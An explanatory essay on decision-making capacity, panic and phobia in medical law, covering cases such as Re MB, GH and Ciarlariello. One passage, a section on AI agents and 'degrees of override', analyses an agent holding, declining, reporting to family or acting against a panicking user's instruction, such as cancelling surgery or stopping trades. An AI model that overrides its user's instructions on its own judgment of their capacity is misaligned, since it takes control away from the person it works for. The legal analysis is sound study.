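# Panic, Decision-Making Capacity and When an AI Agent May Override a User's Instructions

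## What is decision-making capacity, and what would it mean for an AI agent to override someone?

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors and courts use it to determine who gets to decide. An adult with capacity may refuse an operation for good or bad reasons, but somebody else may decide for an adult who lacks it. It is hard to judge whether a terrified patient has capacity, because they can often repeat every fact about the choice and still be unable to act on any of them. A similar question arises when a panicking user gives an instruction to an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, moving money or booking care.

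*Tomophobia, the phobic fear caused by an invasive medical procedure* (Schmid, Wolf and colleagues, 2009) describes a 69-year-old man who came to an emergency department with a heart attack. When doctors told him he needed a bypass operation that same day, he began to hyperventilate, his heart raced, and he felt he was losing control. Sedatives ended the attack. He was afraid of dying from his heart disease, but more afraid of lying unconscious in the hands of surgeons. He had lived with a painful, deforming hip disease for twenty years because he could not face surgery for that either, and one leg had become 4.5 centimetres shorter than the other. He told the psychiatrists he was ashamed of his fear. He accepted a psychiatric admission, medication and therapy, and his symptoms eased. Nobody overruled his refusal of the bypass, and he went home without it.

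### Consent and the presumption of capacity

Operating on someone without their consent is ordinarily unlawful, however much good it would do. In *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, Pope explains to American clinicians that people with capacity may refuse medically necessary care even if they may die without it. English courts agree, and add that patients may refuse for religious or irrational reasons, or for no reason at all.

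Lord Stephens, giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), set out three approaches to judging capacity. Under an outcome test, a person lacks capacity if the assessor thinks their decision is wrong. A status test goes by category, such as age or diagnosis. A functional test is based on how the person makes this particular decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, broadly takes the functional approach. This protects the right to refuse treatment, because under an outcome test patients could refuse only when their doctor agreed.

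The Act's opening principles fit that choice. The law presumes that every adult has capacity, and anyone who says otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Nobody may conclude that a person cannot decide before taking all practicable steps to help them do so. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. In a 2025 case about a woman's capacity to conduct her own litigation, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection case update* (2025), the court warned against treating her behaviour and strongly held views as evidence that she lacked capacity.

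### The English test

The core rule, in section 2 of the Act, is that a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the time, they cannot make the decision for themselves because of an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in how it functions. The disturbance may be temporary. Under section 3, a person is unable to decide if they fail on any one of four elements.

The person must be able to understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing. Simple language and pictures may be used to help them understand. They must also be able to retain the information, even if only for a short time, use or weigh it in reaching the decision, and communicate the decision by some means, such as speech or sign language.

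Fear undermines capacity by impairing a person's ability to "use or weigh" information. In *JB*, Lord Stephens noted that, under the Act, someone may understand what a decision involves but be unable to use that understanding because of a mental disability. The ethicist and doctor Wilkinson applies this to phobias in *Phobias, Paternalism and the Prevention of Home Birth*. Giving one consideration too much weight does not amount to incapacity, but with a severe enough phobia "there is literally no consideration that could outweigh their fear". The heart patient fits either description. Schmid and colleagues say he could always understand the consequences of refusing, but feared the operation more than death. Perhaps he weighed the operation against death and found the operation worse. Or perhaps his fear was so great that no other consideration could have affected his decision, in which case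 he did no weighing at all. The two cases look nearly the same from the outside, and most disputes about fear and capacity are about how to tell them apart.

Two rules limit how readily a court may choose the second reading. First, according to the judge in *Lancashire Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v PM & Ors* (Moor, 2021), the disturbance must leave the person unable to decide; impairing the ability is not enough. This matters here because fear makes deciding harder for almost everyone. Second, under *JB*, courts must not demand a more refined analysis than people with full capacity usually carry out, and many people agree to surgery without much weighing of the pros and cons.

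*JB* requires a court to ask first whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment or disturbance explains any inability. This order guards against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. There must be a "clear causative nexus" between the impairment or disturbance and the inability. According to a case note on Mondaq, the Court of Appeal has since overturned a ruling in which the judge looked only for a "connection" between a man's mental disturbances and his inability to weigh information.

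Rees (2025), in *BV (Medical Treatment) (Renal Cancer; Nephrectomy), Re*, applied the whole test to a man of 64 who almost certainly had kidney cancer and refused to have the kidney removed. BV could say what he wanted. He could also retain the information, since he recalled that he had a tumour and that he had been told he would probably live ten years with the operation and two without it. But he falsely believed that he had lived with an untreated cancer since he was 28, and he believed that prayer would heal him again. He was also frightened and insisted that he would never recover from the surgery, though his risk of a serious complication was 9.2%, against 6% for the general population. His psychiatrist thought the fear out of proportion and found that BV could not apply the facts to himself. The judge held that BV could not use or weigh the information because of his learning disability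 and autism, so the case does little to show whether terror alone would have been enough to establish incapacity.

### The American version

American clinicians assessing decision-making capacity commonly look for four abilities, in a scheme associated with the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. These are understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to one's own situation, reasoning by comparing the options in light of their consequences and one's own values, and expressing a choice. Clinicians can use structured interviews to assess these abilities.

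The two lists largely overlap. The main difference is that the English Act does not list appreciation separately. BV's psychiatrist said that BV understood the words but could not apply them to himself, which is a failure of appreciation. The English judge considered this under "use or weigh". The American list is helpful for a frightened patient because it separates two problems that may need different help. The patient may not believe the danger is real for them, or may believe it completely and be unable to think about anything else.

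Pope notes that in American practice, a doctor who judges that a patient lacks clinical capacity often still has no right to override the patient's stated preference unless a court has also found legal incapacity.

### One decision, one moment

A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Pope gives the examples of a patient who can decide about having a drip placed but not about joining a clinical trial, and of patients who regain capacity once intoxication or agitation passes. In the *Lancashire* case, the judge thought that PM, a pregnant woman recovering from psychosis, might well regain capacity soon, but he still had to decide based on her condition that day.

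This makes a single assessment unreliable when a person keeps changing their mind. In *Powys Teaching Health Board & Anor v NT & Anor* (Theis, 2025), a man with schizophrenia repeatedly agreed to surgery for a bladder tumour and then withdrew. In March 2025, on a day when he was agreeing, a psychiatrist found that he had capacity and remarked that extreme anxiety might make him appear to lack it at other times. The judge called that assessment superficial, partly because it did not examine his earlier refusals. A second psychiatrist found in August that he lacked capacity. Fear played only a minor part in his refusals. He mostly refused because he believed that God had cured him and that the scans were false. But when a scan he had requested at a private hospital also showed the tumour, he told his mother he would have the operation, about eight months after doctors first recommended it.

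### What follows from a finding of incapacity

In England, anyone making a decision for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. This means considering the person's past and present wishes, their beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for them. Baroness Hale, in a 2013 Supreme Court judgment that Rees quotes, said the purpose is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". The patient's wishes are not automatically decisive, but they tend to carry more weight the closer the patient is to having capacity.

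BV had never said he wanted to die. He had told staff he wanted "a future", with a home in the community and his family nearby. He was detained in a psychiatric hospital, and without surgery he would probably die there within two or three years. The judge authorised the operation, partly because it served BV's wish for a future. Roughly speaking, the judge gave more weight to what BV wanted from life than to what he said about the surgery. This reasoning is appealing when someone wants a goal but cannot face what it requires. It is also risky, because almost any refusal can be set against some larger goal the person has mentioned. Under English law, a court can reason this way only after finding that the person lacks capacity.

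The Act also requires the decision-maker to consider whether something less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom would work as well. For BV, the court allowed only necessary and proportionate restraint, under a plan that ran from mild measures to physical force. He had the operation three days after the hearing, and it went well. The plan in *Oxford University & Ors v AX* (Khalique, 2025) was gentler. At three appointments while she was well, AX had asked for a planned caesarean. She then became psychotic and for a time wanted a home birth. The court approved the caesarean on the basis that staff would start with persuasion and would hold her arms only briefly, to give the anaesthetic safely. If she resisted more strongly, they would use no force and would return to court.

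### Fear, phobia and panic

Fear is an ordinary and often sensible emotion. It can change what people do without removing their ability to decide. In *Needle phobia among adult Jordanians* (2023), a survey of 1,182 people, 43.5% reported some fear of injections and 12.4% had decided against an injection because of it.

A phobia is a marked, persistent fear of a specific thing that is out of proportion to the danger, leads the person to avoid it, and interferes with their life. In the Jordanian survey, 28.5% of people described themselves as having a needle phobia. Schmid and colleagues cite a study of 1,920 people that found a 3.5% prevalence of phobias of blood, injections and injury. The populations differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be careful when someone casually says "I'm phobic". Even people with a real phobia usually still have decision-making capacity. Wilkinson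 gives the example of someone with a needle phobia who agrees to a blood test because they understand that it is important.

Panic is an episode that comes on fast, with physical symptoms like the heart patient's racing pulse and hyperventilation, and then passes. A person can panic without having a phobia, and someone with a phobia may go years without panicking by avoiding what they fear. According to Avant's summary of Re MB, an English case about needle phobia, the court said that panic may be evidence of incapacity but does not amount to it.

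A panic-driven refusal is one a person makes while too afraid to weigh anything else. Someone making a considered refusal can weigh the matter, though fear may well be among their reasons. The heart patient first refused during a panic attack. He refused again days or weeks later, when he was calmer and in treatment, so the panic attack does not explain his second refusal.

### AI agents and the degrees of override

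Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. By autonomy they mean how far its developers designed it to run without the user's involvement. They define five levels by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator, for example, makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

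Autonomy in this sense differs from override, which means setting aside a user's current instruction. A highly autonomous agent could work alone for hours and still immediately obey a new instruction, while an agent that asks permission at every step could still refuse a request.

Suppose the heart patient had agreed to the bypass and had an AI agent with access to his email and calendar. At three in the morning, he tells it to cancel the operation. The mildest override is a hold, in which the agent delays the cancellation for a limited time, say until eight, tells him so, and then sends it unless he has changed his mind. A stronger override is to decline to send the message, though he can still ring the hospital himself. Stronger still is to alert a third person, perhaps his daughter or his cardiologist. The strongest is to act against the instruction, for example by writing to the hospital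 to confirm that he is coming.

This order ranks the actions by how far the agent takes the user's place, but a later action is not always more harmful. If the surgical team starts at seven, holding an email until eight has the same effect as refusing to send it. Declining is mild only while the user has another way to do the task. An alert cannot be taken back, and some people would mind their family knowing far more than they would mind an unsent email. A hold also helps only if the patient's refusal is temporary. After a few hours, the real patient would have stopped hyperventilating but would still have refused.

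It also matters whether the user has told the agent to do something or to stop doing something. The wording can mislead, so a better test is whether the agent could comply by doing nothing from that moment on. If it could, the instruction is to stop. "Cancel the operation" is an instruction to do something, because somebody has to send a message. If the agent declines, things stay as they were, and the surgeon will still need the patient's consent in the morning.

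The medical cases above mostly concern the other kind, in which a patient refuses treatment and the question is whether doctors may go ahead anyway. When a patient demands a treatment that the doctor thinks useless, the doctor can usually decline without assessing the patient's capacity. As Baroness Hale said in the same judgment, even a fully capable patient's wishes need not prevail. The strict rules about capacity therefore mainly protect people from having things done to them that they have refused, and they apply most directly to an agent that has been told to stop.

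For such an agent, the four degrees partly overlap. If an agent that trades shares declines its user's instruction to "sell everything" during a crash, the user still holds the shares. But if it declines an instruction to "stop trading", it keeps spending the user's money after the user has withdrawn permission, which is already acting against the instruction. Even if it only delays stopping by ten minutes, it trades without permission for those ten minutes.

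## When have courts found that fear removed capacity?

The leading English case on fear and capacity is *Re MB* (1997), in which a pregnant woman wanted a caesarean but could not bear the needle that had to come first. High Court judges had ruled hurriedly on several similar emergencies in the months before, and the Court of Appeal used *Re MB* to explain how courts should approach them.

### Five days in February

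MB was about 23 and already had one child. She went to an antenatal clinic in late December 1996, when she was about 33 weeks pregnant, and refused to give blood because needles frightened her. She missed three appointments in January, came back in early February and refused again. On 13 February a consultant found that the baby was lying feet first. In that position the umbilical cord can slip down once the waters break and lose its blood flow, which can kill the baby or damage its brain. Her doctors put the risk to the baby at 50% and saw little physical danger to MB. The consultant recommended a caesarean and she agreed.

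She went into hospital the next day, signed the consent form and twice refused blood tests. On the 15th she and her partner asked for the caesarean, but the hospital wanted blood samples first. On the 16th she signed a second form. When an anaesthetist came to put a line into her vein, she refused, and staff cancelled the operation. A consultant anaesthetist then offered to put her to sleep with gas through a mask, and explained that this made her more likely to inhale the contents of her stomach. She eventually agreed.

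On the 18th the consultant anaesthetist explained everything again, including the danger of the mask, and this time she refused the caesarean. By mid-afternoon she would not discuss it with anyone, and then she went into labour. Her GP came at about seven in the evening and found her willing to have the operation if she neither saw nor felt the needle, had no drip, and had no catheter afterwards. A psychiatrist saw her shortly after eight, and she agreed again. At nine she got onto the operating table, saw the mask, pushed it away and refused.

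The hospital applied to the High Court at 9.25 pm. At 9.55 pm Mr Justice Hollis declared that doctors could lawfully operate, insert needles and use reasonable force. MB already had lawyers, and she told her barrister to appeal. Three judges began hearing the appeal at 11 pm and dismissed it at about 1 am. They gave their reasons five weeks later.

### The psychiatrist's evidence

The finding that MB lacked capacity rests mostly on the evidence of the psychiatrist, Dr F. In his note from that evening, he described a "frightened young woman" who was "not exhibiting a psychiatric disorder". But he thought she had a needle phobia, which he called an abnormal mental condition. He said that when people with a phobia meet the object they fear, they panic and think only of getting away from it.

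Dr F was sure that, away from the procedure, MB understood why she needed a caesarean and agreed to it. In the operating theatre, he said, "her fear dominated all". He believed that at that point she could not weigh the information and make a choice, and that she would consent if somebody calmed her down. He also expected her to struggle to weigh the matter for some time after the panic, so he attributed her continued refusal to the panic too.

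That last opinion is hard to test, because if a refusal made well after the panic also counts as a product of the panic, almost nothing MB said that night, short of agreeing, could have been evidence against his view. Dr F had met her only about an hour before she reached the theatre, had not asked how long she had been phobic, and learned from others how she had behaved on the table. But her history supports his opinion. She had been refusing needles since December, weeks before anyone proposed an operation, and she kept asking for the operation itself.

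### How the court reasoned

Lady Justice Butler-Sloss, who gave the judgment, began by saying that a woman with capacity may refuse the operation even if she or her baby will die. If she refuses, a court has no power to authorise it and does not consider her best interests. The court also cannot weigh the interests of the fetus, which in English law has no separate interests of this kind until birth. The judges therefore doubted Re S, a 1992 ruling that authorised a caesarean on a woman with religious objections after a hearing of about twenty minutes. MB could therefore lose the case only if she lacked capacity.

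The court treated panic, like indecision and irrationality, only as possible evidence of incapacity. It defined an irrational decision as one so far from logic or accepted morality that no sensible person who had thought about it could have reached it. Even someone with capacity may make such a decision.

Shock, pain, tiredness and drugs can temporarily take capacity away, but doctors must be satisfied that the ability to decide has gone altogether. The judges treated panic caused by fear in the same way. They asked for "careful scrutiny" of the evidence, because fear of an operation may be a rational reason to refuse it. But fear may also "paralyse the will", leaving the person unable to decide. A phobia might stop a patient from believing what doctors tell her, or, in words the judges borrowed from an 1870 case about a will, one object might force itself on her attention so strongly that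 it shuts out everything else.

MB fitted the latter description. She had consented to the caesarean but refused the prick of the anaesthetist's needle. According to Dr F's evidence, she could not consider anything except the needle or mask. The Court of Appeal concluded that she was "temporarily incompetent", so the doctors could give the anaesthetic if that was in her best interests. The court thought it was, because she wanted a live and healthy baby, and Dr F expected her to suffer lasting psychological damage if the baby died or was disabled, but not from a forced injection.

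MB's barrister had argued that only a disorder or disability of the mind should remove a patient's right to decide. The judges accepted a broader test, an "impairment or disturbance of mental functioning", so a woman with no psychiatric disorder could lose her case. The later Mental Capacity Act uses similar wording. The barrister also complained that the hospital had known about the phobia for weeks and had left the assessment until the last hour. The judges noted that staff had spotted the problem at the antenatal clinic, and said that hospitals should bring such cases to court before they become emergencies.

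The judges' reasoning depends largely on separating MB's fear of the needle from her decision about the operation. Because she wanted the caesarean, they could treat her refusal as an obstacle to her own plan. If she had wanted a natural birth all along, it would have been much harder to tell her panic apart from her wishes. But on the afternoon of the 18th she also refused the caesarean itself, just after a doctor had told her about a real danger of the mask. She may already have been too frightened to think, or she may have been weighing what she had heard. The judges did not examine that refusal separately, and based their finding on what happened on the operating table.

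### Do graver decisions need more capacity?

The judges also relied on a principle from Re T, a case about a pregnant woman who needed a blood transfusion after a car accident. Lord Donaldson said in that case that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Philosophers and lawyers call this a risk-sensitive threshold. If it is right, someone might have enough capacity to refuse a blood test but not to refuse a life-saving operation, even in the same state of mind.

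It is unclear how the principle applies to MB. She needed little capacity to refuse something as minor as a needle prick, but a lot to make a decision as serious as leaving a baby at a 50% risk. The Court of Appeal repeated the principle immediately after observing that MB had refused only the needle, but did not say which decision it had in mind. The outcome probably did not depend on this, since the judges found that she could not make a decision at all and so would have failed at any threshold. The principle would matter more for a patient whose fear had weakened her ability to weigh things without destroying it.

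### The emergency rulings before MB

Hollis had relied on Re L, which another High Court judge, Mr Justice Kirkwood, decided in December 1996. L was in her twenties and had been in labour for some hours when it became obstructed. She wanted her baby to be born alive but could not agree to a needle. Kirkwood held that her phobia was an "involuntary compulsion" that prevented her from weighing the information. The facts and reasoning are close to those in MB.

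The other two rulings are weaker evidence about fear. In Norfolk and Norwich v W (1996), a woman with a history of psychiatric treatment arrived at hospital in labour and denied that she was pregnant. A psychiatrist found no mental disorder. He was unsure whether she could understand or believe what the doctors told her, but he thought she could not weigh it. Mr Justice Johnson agreed, adding that she had to decide under the pain and emotional stress of ordinary labour, which her history made worse. But calming her might not have led her to believe that she was pregnant.

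During that hearing, lawyers brought Johnson an even more urgent case, Rochdale v C. The obstetrician said he had to operate within the hour to save the baby. C had had a caesarean before and said she would rather die than have another. There was no time to find a psychiatrist, and the obstetrician thought she was fully competent. Johnson decided that she was not, because he thought a patient in the throes of labour who seemed to accept her own death could not properly weigh up even the most trivial decision.

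The Court of Appeal doubted that Johnson had the evidence to contradict the obstetrician. That doubt seems justified, because Johnson inferred C's incapacity largely from the choice she made, which is close to the outcome test that English law rejects. C also had an understandable reason for her choice, since she knew what a caesarean was like. If pain and stress were enough to remove capacity, hardly any woman in labour could refuse treatment. The Royal College of Anaesthetists takes the opposite view, that doctors will regard the vast majority of women as competent even in the throes of labour and on opioids.

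*Appeal court rules against compulsory caesarean sections*, a news article on MB's appeal, reported that the High Court had authorised about half a dozen such operations in the previous year, in cases where the women had no representation. The headline is right about the law, even though MB lost her appeal.

### Agoraphobia: GH and An Expectant Mother

In 2021, the Court of Protection, which decides disputes under the Mental Capacity Act, heard two cases about pregnant women with agoraphobia, who were afraid to leave home.

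39 Essex Chambers' *East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust v GH* (2021) describes GH, a 26-year-old woman who had been in labour at home for nearly 72 hours. The labour had become obstructed, and her doctors thought she needed urgent hospital treatment and possibly a caesarean. Earlier, when everyone accepted that she had capacity, she had said she wanted a home birth but would go to hospital if necessary. Her anxiety and agoraphobia then overwhelmed her, and a new assessment found that she no longer had the capacity to decide.

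Mr Justice MacDonald, who began hearing the case at ten at night, accepted that a person may acknowledge a risk of death, weigh it and make an unwise choice anyway. But he found that GH did not accept that the risk applied to her at all as long as she stayed in what she called her "safe space". Her fear seems to have kept her from believing what the doctors told her, which American clinicians would call a failure of appreciation. MB, by contrast, believed her doctors but could not act on what they said. MacDonald authorised staff to take GH to hospital, using reasonable force if necessary. He gave significant weight to her earlier agreement, which was only a few days old.

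The woman in A NHS Foundation Trust v An Expectant Mother was 21, expecting her first child, and had left her house only a handful of times in four or five years. *Capacity, pregnancy, risk and the courts*, a Mental Capacity Law and Policy commentary that quotes the judgment at length, says each outing brought on overwhelming anxiety, shortness of breath, dizziness and palpitations. Nothing suggested that the birth would go badly, but her doctors worried that she would refuse to leave the house if it did. They asked the court to approve a planned hospital admission before labour began.

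Mr Justice Holman found that she could not decide whether to give birth at home or in hospital, because her agoraphobia left her unable to weigh the considerations. Her case differed from MB's panic because she still could not decide when she took part in the hearing by video from home and was not in labour, pain or distress. One psychiatrist also identified a cause other than fear, short-term memory problems that made complex information hard for her to handle.

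She did, however, have capacity to choose between induced labour and a caesarean, and between a local and a general anaesthetic, and she could change her mind until the last moment. She disliked needles but accepted them, and a midwife had taken her blood without trouble just before Holman gave his judgment. Her fear was of leaving home, so it affected only her decision about where to give birth. This is the clearest example of how narrow a finding of incapacity can be. Butler-Cole (2021), a barrister, nevertheless finds it difficult to separate these decisions in *Re: An Expectant Mother*, since a planned caesarean can happen only in hospital. Butler-Cole also thinks it odd to leave the remaining choices until the woman arrives, when she may have come against her will and be at her most frightened.

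### How large was the risk?

Holman relied on statistics about home births. About 45% of young, healthy women who start a first birth at home transfer to hospital before the baby arrives. Roughly a quarter of those transfers are for urgent medical emergencies, which is about 10% of all such home births, and 1 to 2% need an ambulance with blue lights. About one in 200 hospital births ends in a stillbirth or a seriously damaged baby, compared with about one in 100 births that start at home. Holman attributed the difference largely to delays in getting to hospital.

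The 10% chance of an emergency overstates the danger that concerned the court, because the woman would also have had to refuse to go to hospital. If, purely for illustration, she would have refused in one emergency out of five, the chance of an emergency in which she stayed at home would be 10% × 20%, or 2%. Nobody knew the real figure. Butler-Cole reports that the independent psychiatrist expected her to be significantly more co-operative if staff advised a transfer during labour, though he could not guarantee it.

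Both sides agreed that a planned hospital birth was in her best interests. The Official Solicitor, a public official who represented her in the case, also accepted sedation. Garden Court Chambers' *Capacity and best interests* (2021) adds that the parties agreed on encouragement, persuasion and light physical guidance. They disagreed about force, which the Official Solicitor accepted in an emergency but thought disproportionate for a planned admission, when nothing had yet gone wrong. Both psychiatrists said force might entrench her agoraphobia, damage her bond with the baby, give her flashbacks and affect later pregnancies.

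The medical witnesses thought the decision finely balanced. Holman, on balance, authorised force for the planned admission. He reasoned that a catastrophe was unlikely but could hardly be graver, and that the woman was very clear she did not want one. He also concluded that she would have chosen hospital but for her agoraphobia. According to the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Choice, human rights and childbirth in the Court of Protection* (2021), he inferred this from her wish for a healthy baby and the risk of a catastrophe at home. That is fairly weak evidence, because women who freely choose home births also want healthy babies. MB had signed consent forms and GH had agreed to go to hospital if she needed to, so the judges in those cases had each woman's own earlier agreement to what she later refused.

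### Cases since 2023

Severe fear does not always remove a person's capacity, even when their life is at risk. NHS Surrey Heartlands v JH (2023) concerned JH, an autistic man who had what the judge called "incessant" hospital treatment as a child. The Independent reported that he weighed less than six stone (38 kg), that eating caused him stomach pain, and that he told the judge he had a hospital "phobia". In 2017 he had written an advance decision, a document refusing certain tests and treatments in case he later lost capacity. Mr Justice Hayden found that JH had capacity when he wrote it and ruled it valid, telling him plainly that he might die as a result.

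Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions to refuse treatment* notes that the judgment leaves JH's capacity in 2023 unclear. This makes little practical difference, because Hayden said he would not have forced the tests on JH in any case. JH had held his views consistently for years, and had told his GP that he would feel violated and that staff would have to restrain him.

A long-standing fear can shape a person's settled values or keep them from ever considering the alternative. A court has to decide which has happened, and it cannot tell from the age of the fear. Consistency therefore does not fully explain the difference between JH and MB. JH's refusal fitted everything he had said for years, while MB's went against something she had repeatedly asked for. But the expectant mother's fear of leaving home was also years old, and she lacked capacity.

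In several other recent cases, fear was combined with another factor, such as a disability or a false belief. Hayden also dealt with Jordan Tooke, a young man with kidney failure who had a long-standing phobia of hospitals and needles. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report November 2023 HWDOL* (2023), he also had severe learning disabilities. BV, the man with suspected kidney cancer, was extremely anxious about his operation, but Rees recorded that he also wrongly believed his father had died from complications of kidney surgery. Some of his fear would have been reasonable if that had been true.

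A court may find that a patient lacks capacity and still decline to order treatment. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge declines to order dialysis for autistic man* describes the case of JM, a 26-year-old with chronic kidney disease. Everyone agreed that JM lacked capacity, which the judge, Hayden, attributed to trauma and autism together. Hayden still declined to order dialysis because restraining JM would compromise his dignity.

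Fear was therefore the main reason for finding incapacity in only four cases: Re L, Re MB, GH and An Expectant Mother. All four concerned women who were in labour or close to it. Pain and exhaustion may have added to the fear in some of them, and a baby's life was at stake in all of them. English judges are not allowed to count the baby's interests separately, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues that no judge can put the possible death of a viable baby out of mind. Courts might not find incapacity as readily in, say, a terrified man refusing surgery that only he needed.

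### What happened afterwards

The morning after she lost her appeal, MB signed another consent form and co-operated fully with the anaesthetic. She had a healthy boy, and nobody used force. C, the woman in the Rochdale case who had said she would rather die, changed her mind and consented. GH's labour sped up after the hearing, and she gave birth to a healthy boy at home before anyone could carry out the order.

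The expectant mother went into labour at home on 22 May 2021. She contacted the hospital and took 2 mg of lorazepam, a sedative. She resisted at first, but staff and family guided her into the ambulance without restraint, and she had a healthy boy a few hours later. The Court of Appeal did not report what happened to L or W.

In four cases a judge authorised treatment or a transfer that a woman had refused, and staff did not use force in any of them. Butler-Cole sees the same pattern in most disputes about childbirth that reach the court, and offers two explanations. The order itself may make women comply, or women in labour may usually accept medical advice once their own safety or the baby's is at stake, whether or not a judge has ruled. MB's case suggests a third explanation, that panic passes. Dr F had predicted that MB would consent once she was calm, and about twelve hours later she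 did.

If women comply because of the order, their consent is partly a response to the threat of force, but if they would have agreed anyway, the order was unnecessary. MB had signed two forms before any court was involved, which suggests that her final consent was more than surrender. But she signed the last form after hearing that she had lost, so nobody can tell how much the ruling contributed. GH's case fits none of these explanations, since neither she nor the hospital had given way when the baby was born. Holman remarked that one could draw conflicting messages from the case: an apparent emergency may pass without lasting damage, but a hearing of nearly two hours would be far too slow for a real blue-light emergency.

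Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Hospitals go to court only when persuasion has failed or they expect it to fail, so the cases leave out patients who calmed down earlier and those whose refusals the doctors accepted. The cases do not show what would have happened without an order, but they do show that a frightened refusal can be a poor guide to what the same person will do the next day. A hold would have suited MB, whose panic was short and who turned out not to be in established labour that night. It would have helped the expectant mother less, because her fear had lasted for years, and it could have been dangerous for GH if her doctors had been right.

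A woman who co-operates may still disagree afterwards with the court's decision. The judgment does not record why the expectant mother rang the hospital or how she felt about the whole process, questions that Mental Capacity Law and Policy raises. At least one woman who had a caesarean after clearly refusing it stayed angry and at first rejected her baby, though the two later bonded, according to Legal Action Group's *R v Collins, Pathfinder Mental Health Services NHS Trust*. The Court of Appeal noted that some patients in the earlier cases had reacted well to treatment they had refused, but held that this was not strictly relevant to whether a woman had been able to decide. It also held that a competent woman may refuse treatment even if she will later regret it.

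## What must a doctor do when a frightened patient says "stop" partway through?

MB pushed the mask away before anyone had begun to operate, so her doctors could wait while they asked a court what to do. The decision is harder when a patient panics partway through a procedure, because she may have a tube in an artery and there is no time to go to court. The most direct rulings on this come from North America, mostly in lawsuits that patients or their families brought afterwards.

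### The angiogram in Toronto

Giovanna Ciarlariello was 49 and worked on the maintenance staff of Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto. On 20 December 1980, she went to its emergency department with a violent headache. A doctor concluded that an aneurysm, a weak and bulging stretch of artery, had burst in her brain. According to medical evidence at a later trial, 40 to 50% of such patients die within weeks, and 67% die if the bleeding starts again. Before surgeons can repair an aneurysm, they have to find it with an angiogram. A doctor threads a catheter, a thin tube, from the groin to the great artery above the heart, steers it into smaller arteries, and injects dye that shows up on X-rays.

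Bélanger-Hardy (1993), in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*, describes how the doctors sought Ciarlariello's consent to an angiogram. She spoke mainly Italian, and her daughter Vera interpreted. The neurosurgeon told Vera that the test could kill her mother, but didn't tell Ciarlariello, to avoid making her more anxious. Dr Keller, who was to perform the test, did tell her, and she signed the form. But sedatives had made her listless and she seemed to understand little English, so Keller destroyed the form and sent her back so that staff could consult her family. Vera then signed, and the first angiogram went smoothly but was inconclusive. After Ciarlariello had a second violent headache, which suggested another bleed, the doctors repeated the test on 29 December.

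Dr Greco had examined two arteries and started on a third when Ciarlariello began to moan and scream. She breathed faster and faster and drew up her legs. Greco immediately secured the catheter so that it would not break inside her, and Keller ran in from the next room. Ciarlariello's fingers had gone rigid from hyperventilating. When she got her breath back, she said she had had enough and told them to stop the test.

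They stopped and pulled the catheter partway out, and Keller tried to calm her. For a few minutes Ciarlariello could not move her right hand, but she recovered apart from some weakness in it. After about ten minutes, Keller asked whether they could go on, explaining that the one remaining artery would take five minutes. Ciarlariello said they could. Keller gave the last injection, and an extremely rare reaction to the dye left Ciarlariello almost completely paralysed. She and her family sued, and her estate continued the case after she died. This account comes largely from the doctors, whom the trial judge believed wherever the family's version differed.

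The doctors won in all three courts, but the judges disagreed about why. The trial judge held that her outburst had clearly suspended her consent and that her later words had renewed it. The Ontario Court of Appeal treated the decision to resume mainly as a medical one, on which "legal precision must give way to medical judgment". It saw no use in repeating the risks to an anxious woman who had already heard them.

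In 1993, a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada held that a patient's right to decide includes stopping a procedure that has already begun. Once a patient has effectively withdrawn consent, the doctors must stop, unless stopping would threaten her life or cause immediate and serious problems for her health. Justice Cory, who wrote the judgment, recognised that a cry may express pain rather than a change of mind, and held that a doctor who is in doubt must find out which it is. Before going on, the doctor must also tell the patient about any significant change in the risks or in the need for the procedure. Keller had stopped and asked, and nothing important had changed, so the patient's renewed consent was valid.

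Bélanger-Hardy doubts that Ciarlariello freely consented to continue. Keller asked her ten minutes after an episode of extreme anxiety, while she lay on an examination table surrounded by staff, with a catheter in her groin. The Supreme Court barely considered this, probably because the family's lawyers had raised it only indirectly.

The objection is serious because the psychiatrist in *Re MB* expected a patient to have trouble weighing things for some time after a panic. If that is generally true, a "yes" ten minutes later deserves as much suspicion as a "no". But Ciarlariello had agreed to the same test earlier that day and had already been through it once, so her renewed consent at least fitted what she had decided while calmer.

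### When stopping has its own dangers

When Ciarlariello told Greco to stop, the safe response was to stop injecting dye, hold the catheter steady and then decide whether to take it out. Simply letting go risked breaking the catheter inside her artery, which is an emergency in itself. Abandoning the test was also risky. Her surgeon might still not have known where to operate, her aneurysm might have bled again, and a third angiogram would have exposed her to the same risks as the first two. Going on was dangerous as well, and the injection after the pause paralysed her.

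An English dispute shows how the danger can change during a procedure. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case* describes Mrs C, whose doctors began an angiogram through her wrist and then switched to her groin. At some point one of the main arteries of her heart tore. She argued that she had withdrawn her consent before they went in through the groin. The hospital replied that she had lacked the capacity to withdraw it, and that a life-threatening event had already happened by then. Stopping after an artery has torn leaves the patient with the tear, which she may not know about when she says "stop". Similarly, an AI agent that obeyed an instruction to stop after selling one investment, but before buying its replacement, would leave its user with the trade half done.

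### Pain, panic and the word "stop"

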